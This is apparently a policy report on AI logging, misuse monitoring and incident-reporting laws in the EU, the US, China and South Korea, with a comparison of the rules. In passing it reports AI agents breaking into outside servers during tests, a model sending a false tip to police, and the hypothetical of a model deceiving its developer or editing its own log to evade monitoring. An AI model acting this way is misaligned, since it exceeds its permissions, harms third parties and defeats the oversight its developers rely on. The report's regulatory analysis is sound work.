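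*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current text of the act. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system could become dangerous and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The act lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Other providers must decide for themselves which events to log, which is why the draft European logging standard matters.

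Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The system's purpose may call for a longer period, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different one. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If an employer runs a CV-ranking tool on its own servers, which the tool's seller cannot access, only the employer must keep the logs.

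If the tool sends each CV to a model run by another company, that company could apparently still delete its own copy after 30 days, because the six-month rule applies to the high-risk tool. If the seller needs the prompts and answers to make its log useful, it should store them itself.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and alert the authorities and the provider or distributor. This wording fits a faulty product better than a malicious user. If a recruiter secretly used the CV tool to find a former partner's address, the danger would not come from using it as instructed.

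Article 72 gives providers a broader duty, called post-market monitoring. They must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, to check that it still meets the act's requirements. The duty covers misuse indirectly, because providers must also use this data to update their risk assessments, which must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in 2035 could still read the plan for a system launched in 2028, even if the provider had lawfully deleted all the logs from 2028.

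### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the act and postponed its high-risk rules. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with the sensitive purposes listed in the annex, and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

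Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. It has little practical effect so far because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the requirements that providers are supposed to check through monitoring, start only in 2027 and 2028. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, three months before the first of those start dates, to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. The original act required a binding template by February 2026.

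One of the amendments, which took effect on December 2, 2026, comes much closer to a duty to look for misuse. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general image generators as well as those built for the purpose. A provider breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and to "correct observed or reported misuse".

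The new ban does not specify a log or a retention period. Even so, a provider that waited for complaints before correcting misuse would have trouble showing that its safeguards were adequate, because victims often don't know which system produced an image.

The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the act against the largest AI companies. The Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and can order the company to keep any data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. Such an order could interrupt routine deletion, as the US court's order to OpenAI did in 2025.

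### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models, which the act classes as having systemic risk, must assess and reduce that risk, track serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are binding and took effect in August 2025. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

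The code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories to monitoring a model from its release until its withdrawal. They must gather information on its capabilities, tendencies and effects. Signatories that also run products built on the model must monitor it within those products.

The chapter lists eleven methods that signatories must "take into account", which is weaker than a duty to use them. They include:

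- collecting feedback from users and running anonymous reporting channels
- searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model
- logging and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy
- recording breaches of the model's usage rules and any incidents that follow
- monitoring reasoning that the developer hides from outsiders

Elsewhere, the chapter gives filtering and monitoring of inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. A signatory could therefore follow the code without storing every conversation if its other measures kept the risk acceptable. This flexibility allows zero data retention but makes a breach of the code hard to prove.

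The commitment on outside testing is firmer. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with any written reasoning. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. A developer doesn't have to give this access if its model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe.

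If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory must reassess its whole safety framework without waiting for the annual review. This gives a developer a reason to search its logs for near misses, but also a reason not to classify borderline events as such.

Under the code, signatories keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, and descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. Neither period applies to ordinary prompts and answers.

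### NIST's five practices

The most detailed public guidance on monitoring for misuse is NIST's draft AI 800-1, a voluntary US document. Its sixth objective is to monitor and respond to misuse, with five practices aimed mainly at developers of dual-use foundation models.

NIST's Practice 6.1 is to monitor for evidence of misuse. NIST recommends that developers watch every channel through which they distribute a model, protect users' privacy, automate detection, and test their detectors regularly, including with simulated attacks. It suggests first running a detector that uses little compute and then having people check the results, much as the tiered systems at Anthropic and OpenAI do. It also recommends that developers ask the companies that distribute their models to monitor use and share what they learn, which matters most for downloadable models.

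Under Practice 6.2, developers should decide in advance who is responsible for responding to misuse, plan for new kinds of misuse, and consider holding drills. NIST adds that they should plan how a case of misuse will affect later releases, particularly when they can no longer reduce access to the model, as when its weights have been published.

Practice 6.3 is to create channels through which employees, contractors and the public can report misuse, and to protect and reward those who report it. Practice 6.4 is to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue external safety researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. Practice 6.5 recommends paying researchers who find flaws that could lead to misuse.

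Such a safe harbour would probably not have helped the researcher OpenAI banned for examining a Samsung television, because it covers only research on flaws in the AI model. Security researchers who use a model to study other products need a different protection, such as a quick appeal.

For Practice 6.1, NIST also suggests that a developer document a summary of how it monitors each channel and how it checks that the monitoring works. The summary would be useful evidence for an auditor, but the five practices don't specify which log fields to record or how long to keep the logs.

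The guidance has remained a draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments until March 15, 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no step after that date. NIST has also studied why monitoring is difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that best practices and validated methods were still at an early stage. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance and had not settled who should monitor, how often, or how much people should check the work of automated systems.

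These findings weaken the case for writing detailed monitoring methods into law now, since legislators could lock in a poor method, but not the case for requiring companies to measure and disclose how well their own methods work.

### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights, and identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

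The law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it does not require logging prompts or searching them for misuse. If a developer promises to scan all biology conversations and then stops, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises less takes on less legal risk, which could encourage vague frameworks. Publication counters this only if customers, journalists or regulators read the frameworks and object to weak ones.

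SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but its one explicit retention rule requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and establishes an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Like SB 53, it lets developers choose how they monitor users.

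Federal law adds few general duties to monitor use or keep records. Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary participation, and Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity came from its negotiations over export controls. Under the clearest federal record-keeping rule, an online service that finds apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearinghouse and preserve the contents of the report for one year. The statute explicitly does not require companies to monitor their users or search for such material.

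In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. A developer that stopped following SB 53 because of the order would therefore be taking a legal risk.

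### China and South Korea

China imposes the most direct duty to act on misuse. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. If a company discovers a user doing something illegal with its service, Article 14 requires it to warn the user or restrict, suspend or end their access. The company must also keep the relevant records and report to the authorities.

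Article 14 does not say how long to keep those records. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Under Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, a company that gives a user content without a visible label at the user's request must log who received it and keep that log for at least six months.

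The Interim Measures also limit record-keeping. Companies must not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep prompts that could identify a user. In principle, these limits balance the duty to preserve evidence. However, whether a duty to report illegal activity is reasonable depends on what the law prohibits. In China, that includes some political speech, so the same records can expose both fraudsters and dissidents.

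South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, resembles the European approach more closely. Developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Companies that provide high-impact AI, in fields such as healthcare, energy and hiring, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep documents that show what they did. The act's enforcement decree requires them to keep these documents for five years. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

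These documents record a company's safety work, not its users' conversations. For example, a Korean hospital could fully document how it supervises a diagnostic system without keeping the evidence needed to reconstruct an individual patient's case.

### Records in export control and DNA synthesis

Older dual-use laws have much clearer record-keeping rules because they concern individual transactions. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, the parties to an export of controlled goods, software or technology must keep contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records for five years. The period starts at the latest of several events, including the export and any later diversion they know about. Since March 2025, separate US sanctions rules have required that records be kept for ten years.

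The EU's dual-use regulation requires exporters to keep records that identify the item, the quantity, the parties and, where known, the end user and intended use. Exporters must keep the records for five years from the end of the calendar year in which the export took place. For a laser shipped on January 10, 2026, the American retention period would end in January 2031 at the earliest, and the European one on December 31, 2031.

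An export file therefore contains the two details that AI logs most often lack, the customer's identity and the stated purpose. Either may be false, but investigators can check it, and prosecutors can bring charges over a false statement.

Companies that make synthetic DNA keep similar files. US government guidance from 2023 recommends that they screen orders for dangerous sequences, check that customers are legitimate, and keep order and customer records for at least eight years. The guidance is voluntary, but a 2024 White House framework directed federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening mandatory in the EU.

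The American guidance covers the sale of DNA and of machines that make it. A chatbot that helps somebody design a sequence involves neither kind of sale, so its developer has no duty under the guidance to keep the conversation. If investigators traced a dangerous order three years later, they could probably identify the buyer, but the AI conversation that helped the buyer design the DNA might have been deleted after 30 days.

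### Whether an AI answer is an export

Export rules could apply to AI services in two ways, and the law is unsettled on both. One is that remote use of a model might count as an export, a question the Commerce Department left open when it lifted its June 2026 licence requirement for Anthropic.

The other concerns the content of an answer. US rules control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and sending it abroad can be an export whatever the medium. Commerce's earlier advice that remote use is not an export assumed no transfer of controlled technology, so it does not cover answers that contain such technology.

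Most answers are unproblematic because published information is generally exempt. For example, a model can use textbook material to explain to a student in any country how a laser works. The case is also fairly clear when an engineer uploads unpublished drawings of a controlled laser and a colleague abroad asks the company's AI assistant to summarise them. Controlled technology has left the country, and the engineer's employer is the obvious exporter.

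The regulations are hard to apply to an answer that nobody has written before. A model might combine thousands of public facts into a working production method for a controlled sensor. Each fact is exempt, but the method has never been published. The regulations assume that a person or company has the information and decides to send it. But the developer may not know that the method exists, the deployer may see only a customer's question, and the user may be the first person to read the answer. Regulators could plausibly treat the developer or the deployer as the exporter, or decide that the rule doesn't fit the case.

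European law is similarly uncertain. It counts making controlled technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export. It also restricts technical assistance, which can include online advice, if the company giving it knows the work is connected to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Legislators wrote the assistance rule with human consultants in mind, and a court would have to decide whether a company "gives" advice that its model generates.

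Rules that base liability on knowledge could discourage monitoring, because a developer that reads its users' conversations is more likely to learn something that makes it liable. US export rules limit this incentive by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as a form of knowledge. A developer that switched off its monitors to stay ignorant would therefore gain little protection, though one that agreed to zero data retention for ordinary privacy reasons would have a better defence.

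If regulators treated some answers as exports, the five-year rule would conflict with current retention terms. A company that kept all of its 10 million daily conversations would have about 18 billion after five years. It would need to keep only the ones containing controlled technology, but it would have to find them first. A five-year rule limited to vetted customers in trusted access programmes would be easier to follow.

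### The duties compared

| Duty | Who it applies to | Record | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Articles 18 and 72 (Article 18 from the same dates) | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including the monitoring plan | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
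| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (voluntary to sign) | Signatories with the most capable models | Serious-incident documentation; descriptions of models, tests and safeguards | 5 years; 10 years after release |
| NIST AI 800-1, Practices 6.1–6.5 (voluntary draft) | Nobody is bound; mainly addresses developers | Summaries of monitoring, response and reporting | None |
| California SB 53 (binding) | Large frontier developers | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years |
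| New York RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework | None for user logs |
| US law on child sexual abuse material (binding) | Online services that make a report | Contents of the report | 1 year |
| China's Interim Measures (binding) | Public generative AI services | Records of illegal use | None stated; 6 months for network logs under the Cybersecurity Law |
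| South Korea's AI Basic Act (binding) | Companies that provide high-impact AI | Documents on safety measures | 5 years |
| US export controls (binding) | Parties to a controlled export | Contracts, correspondence and financial records | 5 years |
| EU dual-use regulation (binding) | Exporters | Item, quantity, parties and known end use | 5 years from the end of the calendar year |
| US DNA synthesis guidance (voluntary) | Companies that sell synthetic DNA | Orders and customer details | 8 years |

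## Legal duties to report incidents

Reporting laws require a company to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, while retention rules leave the evidence with the company. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions with a reporting duty for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union. California adopted one that September, and New York did in December. China's duty applies when a provider discovers illegal use. The other three laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, so companies may lawfully leave most near misses unreported.

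### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Both use the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
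- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Of the four outcomes, only a breach of fundamental rights can occur without measurable harm. For example, if a hiring tool unlawfully marks down women, that is a breach even if every rejected applicant soon finds a better job. An agent reading patient records without permission might also count, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But if a second login code keeps the agent out, none of the four outcomes has occurred.

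The act also sets a short deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement". The definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* includes unlawful acts that are merely "likely to harm" people's collective interests, which seems to cover some near misses. However, the basic duty is to report serious incidents, so a likely harm may affect how quickly a company must report but not whether it must.

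The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred, or to the AI Office if the Office supervises the system. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

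A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before it tells the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining a faulty model, for example, could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

This duty has formally applied since August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). Like post-market monitoring, it will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The Commission's guidance was due in August 2025, and a draft appeared that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft leaves out the separate duty on developers of general-purpose models.

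### The five-day rule for cyberattacks

That separate duty, in Article 55, already applies. Developers of models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The act gives no number of days. Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills the gap for companies that signed it:

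| What the model's involvement led to | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Signatories must report an incident if they reasonably suspect that the model was responsible, even without proof. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, they must report the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and the root cause. They must send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. They also commit to looking for incidents in news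 stories, research papers and public databases.

Companies file these reports only when there has been a serious incident, so near misses alone don't lead to one. If a company's monitoring has found a pattern that may be connected to the incident, such as a series of near misses, the company should include it in the report.

The cybersecurity category comes closest to covering events that cause no harm, because a thief can steal a model's weights months before using them. But a company could argue that a theft with no further consequences is not a serious incident, since the act's definition requires one of the four outcomes.

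In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. The companies may have had internal procedures. OpenAI told the institute it had formal response plans with thresholds for escalating a problem.

### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four:

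1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

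A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

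Only the fourth trigger covers events without harm, and it is narrow. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not qualify, because the model did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls. An incident in which a model secretly edited its own log to hide a forbidden action might qualify, if it also showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

California requires a company to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), criticises the state for requiring harm before a company must report, but mistakenly says that property damage would be enough. That wording comes from the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, which helps determine which employees the state's whistleblower rules protect.

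A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. It does not have to include logs or a root cause.

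These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office will publish an anonymised annual summary of them from January 2027. Large developers must also regularly send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They could mention near misses in these summaries, but the law does not require them to.

California legislators had earlier passed a bill with a much broader definition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The 2024 bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including theft of model weights and critical failure of technical controls.

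### New York's 72 hours

New York went through a similar change. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered some events that raised the risk of critical harm without causing any. After Governor Hochul reportedly threatened a veto, a compromise replaced much of the bill's text with California's but kept several of the bill's important provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026.

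The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four reporting triggers as California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Developers report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The four pieces of information they provide and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger are the same as in California. The law takes effect in January 2027, and a large developer that fails to report then faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

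The reporting duty covers any developer that has trained a sufficiently large model, but New York's penalty clause applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer with less revenue would break the law by failing to report an incident, but the attorney general could not fine it under that clause.

### Three events under four rules

Consider three invented events:

- **Blocked request:** A user asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent, and a classifier blocks the question.
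- **Harmless intrusion:** A coding agent gets into another company's server during a routine task. It reads no personal data, changes nothing and leaves.
- **Completed attack:** A criminal uses a general-purpose model to break into a chain of shops. The attack causes $40 million in losses but no injuries, and the criminal directs every stage.

| | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and the code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
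|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| Harmless intrusion | No report | Unclear: depends on whether the breach counts as serious | No report, unless the agent also met the deception trigger | Same as California |
| Completed attack | No report, because the system is not high-risk | Report within 5 days | No report | No report |

The completed attack shows how high the American thresholds are. Even if the losses had reached $2 billion, the attack would probably not have qualified, because a person directed it and the definition requires that a cyberattack occur without meaningful human oversight. The EU rule for general-purpose models covers the attack because the rule includes harm that a model contributed to indirectly.

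The case for requiring a company to report a blocked request is weak. It is stronger for a harmless intrusion by an AI agent, because the company has learned that its agent can enter a system it should have left alone, and the next server might belong to a hospital.

### When the evidence is unread

Under all four rules, the reporting period begins when a company learns something, not when the event happens. To compare them, suppose a cyberattack in March 2028 is large enough to qualify under every rule. On March 3, an automated monitor flags the conversations in which the attacker used the model, but the alert sits in a queue. An analyst opens it on April 20 and immediately sees the connection to the attack. The company completes its investigation on April 24.

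| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline counted from April 20 | Deadline counted from March 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | May 5 | March 18 |
| EU code of practice | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement | April 25 | March 8 |
| California | The developer discovers the incident | May 5 | March 18 |
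| New York | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | April 23 | March 6 |

The more natural reading is that the reporting deadlines run from April 20, because nobody at the company knew about the incident before then. But none of the four texts specifies whether an automated alert counts as the company's own knowledge. If a regulator decided it did, the company would have missed every deadline before anyone opened the file.

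New York's wording allows the least delay. The analyst knew enough on April 20 to form a reasonable belief, so a company that waited until its investigation ended would report a day late. For high-risk systems in the EU, a deployer's knowledge can also start the reporting period, so a provider may lose several days if a hospital notices an incident and is slow to tell the provider.

These rules give companies a reason not to check their logs closely, because the reporting deadline doesn't start until they learn of an incident. The monitoring commitments in the European code and in developers' own published frameworks partly offset this. If a developer promised to review serious alerts within a day but left one unopened for seven weeks, it could face a penalty for breaking that promise even if it filed its incident report on time.

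### Harms that build up

Some harms never produce an event to report. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Very few of their conversations would count as serious incidents, and usually no one can establish whether a given conversation made someone worse. Gomez and colleagues call such problems "standing conditions" because they affect many people continuously and have no clear beginning or end.

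A similar problem arises when thousands of people each cause a limited harm. Users of xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. An assessor looking at one image at a time could rate each as moderately serious and never escalate the case. EU financial regulation deals with this by requiring banks to count computer failures with the same root cause together. SB 53, by contrast, defines catastrophic risk by the damage from "a single incident".

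Gomez and colleagues developed an eight-part test for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied it to ten cases. They escalated five, including the Grok images and the psychological harm, largely because the test allowed assessors to group related events. Other assessors might have judged some of the cases differently. The test also does not measure how many of the ten cases the existing laws would cover, and the criticism of those laws is based on a reading of their texts.

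For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance levels, which financial regulators already use for fraud. A company measures the normal rate of a harm and reports when the rate rises too far above it. Suppose a developer checks a random million conversations each week and normally finds signs of a mental health crisis in 700. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 80, which is three times the square root of 700. If the count jumped to 850 after a model update, the developer would have to report it.

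If the law required a report only when the rate rose 10% above the previous month's, a rate that grew by 5% a month would never trigger one, even though it would be about 80% higher after a year. Measuring against a fixed baseline would catch that growth, but harm at the original level would still go unreported, so regulators would also need an absolute limit.

Companies would also have to agree on what to count. Gomez and colleagues point out that OpenAI measures risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic measures conversations that could undermine people's control over their own lives. Regulators can't sensibly compare the two rates. A developer could reduce its reported rate by making its detector worse, so an auditor would need to test the detector.

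### Whether to require near-miss reports

Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because of "detection asymmetry". The developer can see that its model gave someone dangerous help but usually can't see what happened next. The police or a hospital may see the harm without knowing that AI was involved. If the law requires a report only after the developer learns of harm, the one company with early evidence may have no duty to share it.

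Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether the disease spreads. Gomez and colleagues would treat a few AI events the same way, including help with weapons of mass destruction and theft of model weights. They think such a rule makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences.

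Companies worry about having to report too much, too soon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave its advice in slides for a May 2026 workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It wanted governments to define reporting duties precisely, allow time for thorough analysis, and ensure that sharing information voluntarily does not accidentally trigger a legal duty. The forum's members have an interest in a narrow rule because they would have to file the reports, but the concerns are reasonable.

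The number of reports depends mainly on what counts as a reportable incident. If a provider blocked 5,000 requests a day and had to report each one, handling the reports at 15 minutes each would occupy more than 150 officials. A duty to report every serious intrusion by an agent into an outside system would be far lighter. Anthropic found four such intrusions in a search of 481 million transcripts. Allowing incomplete first reports, as the EU already does for high-risk systems, weakens the objection that short deadlines leave no time for analysis.

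Liability is harder to deal with, because a future plaintiff might use a company's near-miss report to show that the company knew about a danger. Exempting the report from public records requests does not by itself keep it out of a lawsuit. New York lets large developers argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but that helps only after a dispute has started.

The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive is a useful model for AI rules. It requires organisations to report some incidents that could cause severe disruption or considerable damage, even if they have not done so, and reporting an incident does not by itself increase their liability. Reporting near misses is voluntary under NIS2. A similar rule for AI could require companies to report a few kinds of dangerous near miss, such as unauthorised intrusions and stolen weights, and penalise them for hiding these events but not for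 reporting them.

These reports might work best if, like pilots' reports to NASA, they went to an agency that cannot impose fines. But regulators would still need a way to act when a report revealed recklessness, so even a well-designed rule would leave companies somewhat reluctant to report.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Europe's first major test of these rules concerns agents that left test environments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed Claude's first three intrusions soon after. On July 31, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). By then, the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies (Reuters, *EU in talks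 with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

On August 2, the Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

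Bloomberg reported on December 4, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources described a possible failure to assess risks during internal research, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the Commission accuses either company of missing a reporting deadline.

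*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the act reaches that far. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies had their incidents during tests, so they can argue that the act did not apply.

The Commission could reply in two ways. First, the exemption does not cover tests of a model that is already on sale, so the release date of each model matters. Second, Article 2 excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and a model that breaks into another company's server is acting in the real world. The companies could answer that the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and that they meant to keep their models inside one.

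The exemption makes sense for an experiment that affects nobody outside the laboratory. It is much harder to justify once a test has harmed a third party, because the harm is the same whether or not the model has been released. But the Commission has to apply the text as legislators wrote it. If a court accepted the companies' reading, a developer might have to report an intrusion by a model it had released, but not an identical intrusion by a more capable model it was still testing.

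## Voluntary sharing with other developers, police and governments

Outside China, reporting laws let AI providers decide whether to report most near misses and most suspected misuse. Other developers, police and governments therefore usually learn what a provider found in its logs only if the provider chooses to tell them.

### Operations that use several models

After two years of publishing reports on misuse, OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat actors rarely use only one platform, and that some use different AI models at different stages of their work. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that combined ChatGPT with other tools, including social media profiles, to pose as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. OpenAI could see the text these users requested, but only the social media companies could see who received it, and a victim's bank would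 see any payment.

In another case, ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI found that the operator relied on more than one AI model. A refusal in one company's log is therefore weak evidence that the work stopped.

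### What companies can share

The simplest thing to share is an indicator, a technical trace that another company can search for, such as an internet address, a web domain or the hash of a malicious file. Indicators are quick to check but go out of date when an attacker changes address. Descriptions of an attacker's methods last longer and need not name anybody. Another company's engineers can use them to decide which pattern of requests to look for.

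Companies can also share account links, which are claims that the same person or group controls accounts on two services. These are very useful to investigators but risky to share, because they concern identifiable customers and may be wrong. If Larkfield mistakenly told five other companies that a customer was an attacker, and all five banned the customer, that person would lose access to six services because of one error. The other five companies could not properly hear an appeal, because they would never have seen the evidence. They could avoid these problems by treating Larkfield's warning as a reason to search their own logs, not as sufficient grounds for a ban.

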